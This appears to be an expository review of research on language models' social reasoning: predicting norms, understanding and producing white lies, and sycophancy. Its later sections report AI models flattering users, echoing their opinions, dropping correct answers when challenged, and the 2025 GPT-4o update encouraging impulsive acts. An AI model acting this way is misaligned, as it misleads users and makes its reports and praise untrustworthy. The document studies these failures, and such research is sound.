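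*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on questions about patients who drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. The models held patients responsible for their behaviour about as much as people did, but tended not to describe them as at fault, which is the opposite of what a general tendency to blame would produce.

For the large models, Gu and colleagues' conclusion holds in a weaker form. These models can use what they infer about Mary, but reliably only when a prompt directs them to her knowledge and lets them reason about it. It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from a preference for negative answers. Neither study includes a model released in 2026, so current models may do better.

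### Predicting what most people find appropriate

Models do very well when nobody in the story is mistaken, so ignorance of norms probably doesn't explain why they do badly when somebody is. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked models to predict the average ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had judged the appropriateness of 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9.

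GPT-4.5's predictions differed from the group's average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. Even rounded to whole numbers, like the human ratings, its predictions were closer to the average than those of 553 of the 555 participants. On that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because people gave their own opinions instead of predicting the average. If a participant's opinion differs from the average, the difference counts as her error, even if she knows the average exactly. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are largely people's estimates of a shared norm, but they agree that future studies could give both sides the same task. The models' predictions are impressively accurate even without the comparison.

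The four models also tended to make the same mistakes. All but GPT-5 underestimated how appropriate it is to read in church, perhaps because they treated reading as a private activity, although congregations read hymns and prayers together. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, although a mumble disturbs other people less than normal speech.

Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) used harder cases in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. Their test describes 12 difficult situations in teams, each with four possible responses, and the test-taker picks the best and the worst. Ratings from 109 experts determine the correct answers, and scores run from −24 to 24. A group of 276 people applying to become pilots averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5 and the you.com assistant 16.8, all significantly better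 than the applicants. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) did about as well as the applicants.

These averages don't show some odd failures. In one situation, 59% of the applicants chose the best response, but none of the five chatbots chose it in any of ten attempts. Gemini and the you.com assistant sometimes chose the same response as the best in one attempt and the worst in another. Since the test supplies four responses, it measures whether a chatbot can recognise good conduct, not whether it would think of it.

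A model can rate an act correctly but mispredict how others will respond. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that most of the closed models it tested rated appropriateness much as people did. But the models predicted that people would punish violations and intervene more than people themselves did, and their answers varied less. A chatbot could therefore correctly call a remark rude but mistakenly warn that everyone in the room would object.

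### Norms in other societies

The experts in Mittelstädt and colleagues' study were Western, and Strimling and colleagues asked only about the United States. Models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of 150 everyday scenarios in each of 90 societies. They compared these estimates with survey ratings from more than 25,000 people in those societies.

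For each scenario, the researchers divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages:

standard deviation of estimates / standard deviation of survey averages.

A value of 1 means that the model expects societies to differ as much as they do. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so they predicted societies to be much more alike than they are. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

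The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little. However, no model prompted in either English or Arabic recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

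When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings resembled their ratings for the United States. Someone who asks for advice without saying where she lives may therefore get an answer based on how the model rates behaviour in the United States.

The survey relied on volunteers, mostly students, who may not represent their societies. The sampling probably does not explain the models' poor results, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. The models may lack the knowledge, or the prompts may have failed to bring it out.

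### How a good predictor of norms can misjudge Mary

The American scenarios consist of an act (*a*) and a situation (*s*), such as laughing at a job interview, and do not say that anyone is mistaken about anything. A model can predict the average rating from those two things alone. To judge Mary, it also has to consider what she knows. If it ignores this, its rating will in effect be an average over what people in such cases usually know:

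*r*(*a*, *s*) = P(knows) × *r*(*a*, *s*, knows) + P(does not know) × *r*(*a*, *s*, does not know).

Suppose people would rate paying for mouldy chips 1 out of 9 for appropriateness if the buyer knew about the mould and 8 if she didn't. People who write about mouldy food have usually noticed the mould, so a model might learn from text to expect that the buyer knows 90% of the time. Its rating would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. This is accurate as an average over the cases it has read about, but very unfair to Mary, who didn't know about the mould and deserves the 8. The example doesn't show that models calculate this way, but it shows how a model could predict norms well and still misjudge individuals.

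SimpleToM contains only cases where this shortcut fails. If people know the relevant facts 95% of the time, a model that judges everyone by the facts will treat 95% of them fairly and still get every SimpleToM judgement wrong. Users would rarely notice the problem in everyday use.

The cases people bring to a chatbot may include more of these exceptions, because people often ask for advice after a hidden fact has come out. Suppose a user's sister brought peanut biscuits to a birthday party, and the user's son, who is allergic, ended up in hospital. The user asks whether her sister was out of line. A model that correctly judges that nobody should bring peanuts to a party for an allergic child could still blame the sister unfairly. She may not have known about the allergy, so the model should ask whether she did before taking sides.

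## White lies and polite wording

Suppose Lisa had known that Jill's curtains were new and Jill had asked for her opinion, but Lisa still thought they were horrible. Many people in her place would call them lovely. This would be a white lie, a false statement made to spare someone's feelings or keep relations smooth. To tell it well, Lisa has to realise that Jill can't tell what she really thinks, predict that the truth would hurt, and recognise that praise is expected. A white lie takes both belief inference and social judgement, and the speaker also has to come up with the words herself.

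### Children who praise a gift they dislike

In 1984 the psychologist Carolyn Saarni reported an experiment in which children aged about six to ten got an attractive reward for helping an adult, then a dull baby toy for helping again. The youngest often looked disappointed. Older children, especially girls, more often smiled and thanked the adult. According to *Children’s spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes*, children aged three to five show their disappointment even more openly, and children are around ten before they understand why an expression suits one situation and not another. By then they have known for several years that people can hide their feelings.

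Talwar and Lee (2002), in *Emergence of White-Lie Telling in Children Between 3 and 7 Years*, used an easier situation, in which children had no disappointment to hide. Before each child took a photograph, an experimenter with a visible mark on the nose asked, "Do I look okay for the photo?" Most of the children told a white lie. Undergraduates who watched videos of the children could not tell those who lied from those who had seen an unmarked nose and answered truthfully.

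Talwar, Murphy and Lee (2007) gave a disappointing present to children aged three to eleven. About two thirds told the giver that they liked it, and the proportion rose with age. Dobrin-De Grace and Ma (2023) note that children also get better at making such lies convincing as they grow older, for example by smiling a lot or explaining what is good about the present.

A child who says that a marked nose looks fine may be trying to be kind, repeating a polite phrase, or avoiding an awkward moment. Researchers can separate these motives by varying how much the other person needs the lie. In *Children tell white lies to make others feel better* (2015), children judged the artwork of someone who was either sad about it or indifferent. From the age of seven, they were more likely to tell a white lie to the sad artist. Five-year-olds showed only a trend in that direction.

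*Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which children told more white lies when the artist was present and when the artist hoped for praise. The second effect was stronger in older children. Children aged nine to eleven were also more likely than four- and five-year-olds to tell the truth when it served the artist's long-term goals, especially if the artist was absent. The older children seem to be starting to distinguish what would please someone now from what that person would want to hear on reflection.

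### Keeping the lie up

A white lie often leads to further questions. A child who says she loves a present may have to explain what she will do with it. Talwar and Lee studied such questions in another 2002 experiment, though the lie was about breaking a rule. They told children aged three to seven not to peek at a toy behind them and left the room. Most of the older children who peeked denied it. Their faces did not reveal the lie, but many revealed it by naming the toy when the experimenter asked them to guess what it was.

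To avoid this mistake, a child has to think about what the experimenter believes the child knows, which is a second-order belief. In a later study by Talwar's group, 79 children aged six to twelve received a disappointing gift. 47 said that they liked it, and 25 of those kept up the lie under further questioning. The children who lied had better working memory and self-control than the truth-tellers, and those who kept up the lie also did better on theory-of-mind tests. Older children were also better at keeping up the lie, so the study does not prove that understanding beliefs helped children do so.

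Yeter, Kooi and colleagues found in *It takes one to know one* that theory of mind also helps children detect lies when the liar lets slip a revealing detail.

Some children tell white lies at three, before most can pass a standard false-belief test. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* notes that three- and four-year-olds also judge lies told for someone's benefit more favourably than harmful ones. Children can therefore use polite phrases before they understand the minds involved. The same may be true of a language model, which was trained on many thank-you letters, so a kind falsehood in its output is weak evidence that it knows why people tell such lies.

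### Why Jamey says he has to work

In *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested whether models understand the white lies that other people tell. They outlined 100 situations and had GPT-4o turn each into a conversation one step at a time, so that it never had to invent a white lie. In one conversation among four friends, Jamey tells Marithza while Pearl is away that upscale restaurants are expensive and that he prefers casual places. Pearl comes back and suggests trying a new Italian restaurant at the weekend, and Jamey says he has to work.

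Readers are meant to infer that Jamey invented the work to keep Pearl from feeling bad about choosing an expensive restaurant. As in the Strange Stories, models had to answer whether his statement was true and why he made it. A model that identifies the falsehood but not the motive could classify Jamey as an ordinary liar. Other questions covered what each friend knew and who could tell that he was lying.

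People scored above 85% on every kind of question. Liu and colleagues report results for nine models, though they name only eight. The best model identified both the falsehood and the kind motive less than half the time.

Results differ widely between kinds of lie, which the average does not show. The table gives the multiple-choice results for two models that reasoned step by step. The numbers of questions can be worked out from the percentages.

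| Purpose of the lie | Questions | Falsehood: GPT-4o | Falsehood: DeepSeek-V3 | Motive: GPT-4o | Motive: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of something politely | 36 | 72% | 44% | 25% | 50% |
| Protecting a child's belief in Santa Claus or the like | 9 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Comforting someone, for example about a death | 7 | 86% | 71% | 0% | 100% |
| Building someone's confidence | 16 | 56% | 50% | 81% | 94% |
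| Hiding a mistake | 16 | 63% | 75% | 88% | 88% |

DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive 75% of the time overall, but it got half of its 36 answers about polite excuses wrong. On the other four kinds of lie, it was right 45 times out of 48 (94%), about as often as people were overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge for lies about Santa Claus or death. An excuse like Jamey's requires them to connect a remark about prices with an invitation that comes much later.

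GPT-4o's score of zero on comforting lies is harder to explain. The other two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, also chose the wrong motive on all seven questions, while every model from the other developers chose the right one each time. With so few questions, this split may reflect how the models reacted to the wording of the options more than how well they understand comforting lies.

Models also detected fewer lies when the conversation did not contradict the lie. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 79% of lies when someone had stated the truth outright, 52% when the truth was only vaguely at odds with the lie, and 35% when nobody had stated the truth. GPT-4o's scores fell less across the same three conditions, from 79% to 70% and 61%.

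Jamey's excuse shows why the last group is difficult. Nobody in the conversation says he is free that weekend, and a person who dislikes expensive restaurants may also have to work. As with Lisa's ignorance of the new curtains, the accepted answer is only the most likely explanation, so a model that answers that his excuse is true hasn't contradicted the text.

### How much the scores establish

The comparison with people is based on 12 participants, who answered questions about 15 of the 100 conversations. They gave 35 correct answers out of 38 on falsehoods (92%) and 36 out of 38 on motives (95%). The sample is small, and nine of the participants were annotators who had qualified for the work, so they may have read more carefully than most people. But if the 38 answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the score on motives would run from about 83% to 98%, so the gap between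 people and GPT-4o, which scored 54%, is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

When Liu and colleagues asked the models to explain the lies in their own words, DeepSeek-V3's score on motives fell from 75% to about 30%, and GPT-4o's fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%, depending on the scoring method. A model may identify a kind motive on a list but fail to produce it unprompted. Similarly, GPT-4 identified Lisa's ignorance only when the question offered two possibilities.

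The size of the drop is uncertain because the scoring was automatic. Two of the three methods matched each answer to the closest option by comparing words or estimated meaning, and the third used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. Suppose a model writes that Jamey would rather not go to an expensive restaurant. A human marker might give it half a point for seeing through the excuse, but an automatic method has to pick one option and may pick the wrong one, that Jamey doesn't want to spend time with Pearl.

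The scoring methods also gave different results. Llama-3.3's answers scored 11% under one method and 24% under another. DeepSeek-V3 did not favour its own answers when judging, since it gave them the lowest of their three scores. No human participants answered the open questions, so it is unknown how far a human score would have fallen under the same rules.

Some of the worst results probably have little to do with white lies. In the category of comforting lies, the reasoning model QwQ answered only 5% of yes-or-no questions about who could detect the lie correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. It also answered every multiple-choice question about plain facts incorrectly. The most likely explanation is that it often failed to answer in the required form. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning models, though similar errors of form may account for some of the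 poor results. DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the company's ordinary model on most kinds of question, while OpenAI's did worse than GPT-4o.

They also report that models were better at tracking what each character believed than at working out who could see through the lie, a gap like the one in SimpleToM. The clearest result is that the models often missed the considerate motive behind an ordinary excuse. All of the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

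### A formula for tact

Explaining Jamey's excuse is different from choosing what to say in his place. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) describes that choice mathematically. For example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Her true opinion is a rating on a scale from zero to three hearts. She wants to inform Bob, make him feel good, and appear well-meaning, so she picks the remark that best satisfies the three goals together.

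Ann scores each remark by imagining what Bob will conclude from it. The score for informing is ln P(*s* | remark), the natural logarithm of the probability Bob will give to *s*, the number of hearts she really has in mind. This score is zero if the remark makes him certain of the truth, and lower the more it misleads him. The score for kindness is the number of hearts Bob will expect, on average, after hearing the remark.

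The example below uses invented probabilities to show how the first two goals conflict. Suppose Ann thinks the poem deserves no hearts.

| Remark | Bob's probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 hearts | Informing | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 | ln 0.90 = −0.105 | 0.10 |
| "not amazing" | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05, 0 | ln 0.50 = −0.693 | 0.55 |
| "amazing" | 0.05, 0.35, 0.40, 0.20 | ln 0.05 = −2.996 | 1.75 |

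Bob doesn't fully believe "amazing", because he knows that Ann may be trying to please him. He still expects 1.75 hearts on average, so the lie is kinder than the truth. To get a remark's total, Ann multiplies its score for each goal by the weight she gives that goal, then adds the results. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, "not amazing" gets 0.4 × (−0.693) + 0.6 × 0.55 ≈ 0.053.

| Weight on informing, weight on kindness | "terrible" | "not amazing" | "amazing" |
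|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | **−0.105** | −0.693 | −2.996 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.018 | **0.053** | −0.148 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.301 | **0.801** |

The same calculation can produce bluntness, tact or a lie, depending on how much weight Ann gives to informing Bob and to being kind. If she cares only about informing him, she says "terrible". As she gives kindness more weight, she first moves to the evasive "not amazing" and then to a white lie.

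Yoon and colleagues assume that speakers are more likely to choose remarks with higher totals, but don't always choose the highest. The probability of each remark is proportional to e^(α × total), where α measures how consistently the speaker chooses the remark with the highest total. With α = 10 and the middle weights, Ann would say "not amazing" 54% of the time, "terrible" 38% and "amazing" 7%. The full model also subtracts a small penalty for longer remarks.

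### Why people say "not terrible"

When the speaker in the toy case has two goals, the evasive remark "not amazing" has the highest total only if the weight on kindness is between about 0.57 and 0.66. Real speakers are indirect more often than this narrow range suggests.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues began with only two goals, informing and kindness, in *Talking with tact*. They then extended the model to remarks such as "It wasn't amazing" in *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing*. In the 2020 version, Ann has a third goal, which is to be seen as someone who cares about both honesty and kindness. The model scores this goal as the logarithm of the probability that Bob will attribute to her the mix of motives she wants him to see. A speaker who cared only about honesty would say "terrible", and one who cared only about kindness would say "amazing". If Ann says "not terrible", Bob can infer that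 she was trying to be both honest and kind.

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 Americans what a speaker like Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. The participants built each answer from "It was" or "It wasn't" and one of "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". When the poem deserved no hearts and Ann had both goals, they favoured "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad". Only the version of the model with all three goals reproduced this strong preference.

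The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 96% for a version without kindness, 92% for one without self-presentation and 83% for one with informing alone. A stricter comparison, which penalises a model for being able to fit almost any data, still favoured the full model over the version without kindness by a factor of at least 50,000.

Yoon and colleagues then estimated the weights that best explained people's choices.

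| What the speaker wanted to be | Informing | Kindness | Self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The weight on kindness rose when the speaker wanted to be kind, as expected. Self-presentation had the largest weight throughout, even though the instructions never mentioned it. Because the weights apply to scores in different units (logarithms and hearts), a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean that people care more about that goal. The estimates describe patterns of choice among eight possible answers and do not establish that people calculate this way.

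Speakers may also be polite partly out of habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes a model that combines a speaker's aims with what her community usually says, and tests it with an artificial language. Habit matters when comparing people with language models because a language model could reproduce a community's usual phrases without weighing anyone's feelings.

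### When people and models write their own feedback

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, first gave the same multiple-choice task to language models. The answers from models with about eight billion parameters had almost no correlation with people's answers. GPT-4o's answers came closest, with a correlation of about 0.75. Larger models could use "wasn't terrible" as people did, but they tended to repeat one answer on questions where people's answers varied. They also sometimes softened criticism when the instructions asked only for information.

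Zhao and Hawkins then let people and models answer in their own words instead of choosing from set options. They collected 624 answers from 156 people in the United States and Britain, and another 624 from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Only 42% of the answers (527) rated the work with a simple adjective, and just 35 of those used a negation such as "wasn't terrible". People and models do use negation, the strategy at the centre of Yoon and colleagues' experiment, but they seldom need it when they can say anything they like.

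Zhao and Hawkins classified what people and models did instead, using categories from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Positive politeness builds rapport through means such as compliments, thanks and optimism. Negative politeness avoids imposing on the listener through means such as apologies, questions and hedges like "maybe". A speaker can also hint, by calling a bad performance "interesting", or be blunt. People and models mostly used positive and negative politeness, and both used more positive politeness as the work got better.

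An earlier version of the study, *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models* by Zhao and Hawkins, includes answers written for a speaker who wanted to be both kind and informative about a poem that deserved no hearts. A person wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A model praised the effort and the poem's potential, then added that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement".

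The person's compliment looks like a white lie, since nothing in the story suggests that the poet has talent. The model's answer seems more honest and more useful, but the model made up the weakness in rhythm, because the story gives only a rating and no poem. This was reasonable in a task about what a character might say, but it would be a serious fault in feedback on a real poem.

A separate group of 156 people then compared human and model answers to the same situation and chose the model's answer 66% of the time. The preference was strongest when the speaker wanted to be informative (72%) and weakest when the story gave no goal (58%). Models also adapted their answers well to the speaker's goal. Readers preferred a model's answer written for the stated goal to one written for a different goal 75% of the time, compared with 66% for human answers.

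It is unclear why readers preferred the models' wording. The preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in their politeness strategies, and differed only slightly in vocabulary. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some readers ignored the stated goal and picked whatever sounded nicer. The readers were also judging remarks made to someone else, and a poet might care less about elegant phrasing than about whether the critic had liked the poem. The human writers were paid participants typing a reply for a fictional character, and they might have tried harder with a friend's poem.

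### Hedges on good work

People and models differed most clearly when the work was good. As ratings rose, people hedged less and praised the work directly. Models kept hedging, even about work that deserved two or three hearts, and most noticeably when the goal was to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to avoid harm may have caused this, but they did not test different kinds of training.

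Needless hedging makes praise harder to interpret. Zhao and Hawkins give the example of a model that calls an analysis "reasonably sound". The person who wrote the analysis can't tell whether the model has found a weakness or just usually words its approval that way.

A hedge is less informative when the speaker also hedges often about good work. Suppose good and mediocre work are equally common, and a human colleague hedges about 60% of mediocre work but only 10% of good work. After a hedge, the probability that the work is mediocre is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86. If a model hedges about 60% of mediocre work and 50% of good work, the probability is only 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55. A user can learn almost nothing about quality from the model's hedge, but if she interprets it as she would a colleague's, she will think that her good work is mediocre.

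Lisa was blunt when she should have been careful, whereas these models hedge when a plain remark would hurt no one. Both misjudge what the listener will take from the remark. Users may learn to ignore these phrases over time, but they would then also miss the hedges that matter.

### Estimating the weights inside a model's choices

Zhao and Hawkins left out the speaker's goal and checked which instructed goal each model's answers most resembled. This is close to estimating weights for the models, which they did not do. GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when told to be informative (a correlation of 0.99). Llama-3.3-70B's answers were closest to those for a speaker who wanted to be both informative and kind (0.80). Models that all seem polite can therefore favour different goals when none is specified.

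In 2025, Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and colleagues fitted Yoon and colleagues' formula to language models. They found that reasoning models put more weight on informing than on kindness. They also tracked open models through training on preference data and found that these weights shifted most early on. The choice of pretrained model had a more lasting effect than the preference data or the training method. A model's balance between truth and kindness may therefore depend partly on what it learned before preference training.

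In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues used a related approach to study remarks that are useful but not strictly true, such as giving a rounded time. Training on human feedback made models both more honest and more helpful, while step-by-step reasoning led them to favour helpfulness over honesty. "Helpful" here means leading the listener to a good decision, so the result doesn't conflict with Murthy and colleagues' finding about kindness.

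Such weights summarise which remarks a model chooses, but they do not show whether the model internally represents Bob's disappointment. A model could have a high weight on kindness because it predicts how Bob will feel, or because praise usually follows the question "How was my poem?" in its training text.

### Should a model tell white lies?

Liu and colleagues, who made TactfulToM, ask whether models should tell white lies or only understand them in order to interpret people. They say they do not advocate building models that tell them, and they question whether models should match human social behaviour completely.

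The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 rules out even the white lies that many people consider harmless, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike. Children learn to tell this same lie in the disappointing-gift experiments.

A ban on white lies has drawbacks. A woman with dementia may ask every morning where her late husband is, and she will grieve again each time she hears the truth. Some carers would say that he is at work. A companion chatbot that is not allowed to lie can ask her about him or talk about their wedding, but if she insists on an answer, it must either hurt her with the truth or visibly avoid the question. A five-year-old who asks whether Santa Claus is real poses a similar problem, because an evasive reply may give the answer away.

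The main argument for a ban is that white lies erode the trust they depend on. In the toy case, "amazing" raises Bob's expectation to 1.75 hearts because he thinks Ann may mean it. If a model said "amazing" about every poem and Bob knew this, he would learn nothing from the word. If he had started out thinking zero, one, two and three hearts equally likely, he would still expect the average, 1.5. Even the writer of a wonderful poem would get no more encouragement than that. A widely used model could make its praise uninformative for millions of users at once, far more people than one flattering friend could affect.

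Many human white lies also serve the person who tells them. Jamey's lie spares Pearl's feelings, but it also gets him out of an expensive dinner. In TactfulToM, polite excuses and lies that hide a mistake make up 52 of the 84 questions about motives. A chatbot has no social plans to avoid, and if it hid its own mistakes to keep a conversation pleasant, the user could act on those mistakes. The case for letting models lie is therefore strongest for lies that benefit only the listener, such as those meant to comfort or encourage.

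A truthful speaker can still be polite. If a poem deserves no hearts, calling it "not amazing" is true, while calling it "not terrible" is a small lie, even though it sounds modest. A model that has read the poem can also praise one good line and suggest a change to another. But true statements can mislead too, and a ban on false statements would not prevent this. A poet who hears only about her one good line may conclude that the rest is fine.

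Even a model that never tells white lies has to understand them. Suppose Pearl shares the group's messages with a chatbot and asks it to find another weekend when Jamey can come to the Italian restaurant. If the chatbot takes his excuse literally, it will suggest a date, and he will have to invent another excuse. If it recognises that the restaurant is too expensive for him, it can suggest somewhere cheaper or the cooking night the group was already planning, without lying to Pearl or revealing Jamey's real reason.

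## Whether pleasing people shows knowledge of them

Critics often accuse chatbots of telling users what they want to hear, but chatbots may be able to do this without knowing what a particular user wants, even though it seems to require that knowledge. A shop assistant who tells every customer that the coat suits them will please most of them without knowing anything about them. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, may work in the same way.

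### How ratings can reward agreement

Suppose a user shares her poem and a model drafts two replies, one full of praise and one that points out a weak second verse. A rater may prefer the praise because it is pleasant to read. On a factual question, the rater may prefer a reply that repeats the user's mistake because the rater believes it too. The reward model learns from such choices to score agreement slightly higher, and training then makes agreement more common.

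In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for replies that match the user's views in human ratings that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, and raters also favoured truthful replies. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

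Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. If raters choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time when two replies are otherwise equal, its reward score is higher by ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24. A common method maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.24/β). With β = 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time would agree about 92% of the time.

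Real training rewards many things at once, so the effect is less predictable. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies more and more strongly against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's general instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

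OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

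OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not report experiments that separate the effects of the changes. The explanation is still plausible, because a thumbs-up records only that one reply pleased one user at that moment. A model trained on such ratings from millions of users learns what people tend to like, and it can do so without working out what any particular person wants.

### Agreement before the ratings

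Human ratings may not cause most of the habit. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The first version was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third also went through preference training. The table gives the average rate of sycophantic replies to requests for personal advice and similar messages.

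| Model | Text only | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase came from the example answers. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models echoed users' opinions and abandoned correct answers under pressure. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

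These models are small, and the result does not fully rule out human ratings as a cause of the habit. Developers often take example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, and those models may have learned the habit from ratings. A later reward can also strengthen an existing habit, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings. In Anthropic's set, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a set from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, though a model could still learn from such cases to agree with users in general.

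Automated graders can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony guide rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with guides that stressed such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the guides stressed the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the difference is not an estimate of the effect in commercial chatbots.

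### A habit of agreeing or a picture of the listener

A model can learn to agree in any of these ways without representing the user. Researchers can change the information the model has about the user to study whether it also adjusts to that person.

| What changes | A general habit of agreeing predicts | Adjusting to the listener predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The user's stated view | The reply follows the stated view, whoever holds it | The reply also depends on who holds the view and how much it matters to her |
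| The user's identity | The same reply to the same question | A different reply if this user would want one |
| The user's mood | The same amount of agreement | More comfort for someone upset, more candour for someone who wants it |

Most early experiments varied only the opinion the user stated. The five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 were more positive about a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user said she liked it, and more negative when she said she disliked it. A model can do this just by repeating the opinion in the prompt. The assistants also gave more positive feedback when the user said only that she had written the text. To do this, a model has to connect writing something with hoping for praise, but nearly all writers hope for praise, so making the connection requires little knowledge of the particular user.

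Other results look even more like a habit. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) reports that a model that is willing to change its answers does not necessarily change the right ones. However, models do not copy every opinion. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* varied the moral rating a user gave and found that strongly positive ratings had little effect or pushed models the other way.

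Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing whether models adjust to a listener. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, each containing a claim or self-assessment, and gave them to 14 models with a one-paragraph profile of the message's user, a profile of someone else, or no profile. The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while the wrong profile barely changed it. This increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

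If any personal information could trigger the habit, the models would have responded to both profiles. They must have detected some connection between the profile and the message, but they need not have predicted what would please the user. For example, if a profile describes a keen gardener and the message makes a false claim about roses, the model may agree because the user seems like an expert. A test to separate these explanations would use two equally relevant profiles, one of a gardener who enjoys being corrected and one of a gardener who hates it.

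Some of the increase looked like a general habit. A long conversation full of personal details also raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the details belonged to a different user. An equally long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points.

Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed very open to it. We would expect this gap if the models adjust to the listener, but the comparison is between different messages rather than the same message written in different tones. The automated grader also considered the user's openness when deciding whether agreement was appropriate, which may have affected the gap.

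The evidence on mood is more limited. In 2026 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* that training models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. The warmer models were especially likely to endorse a false belief when the user sounded sad. They were therefore responding to the feelings the user expressed, though sad messages may simply prompt consoling language.

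### Looking for the user inside the model

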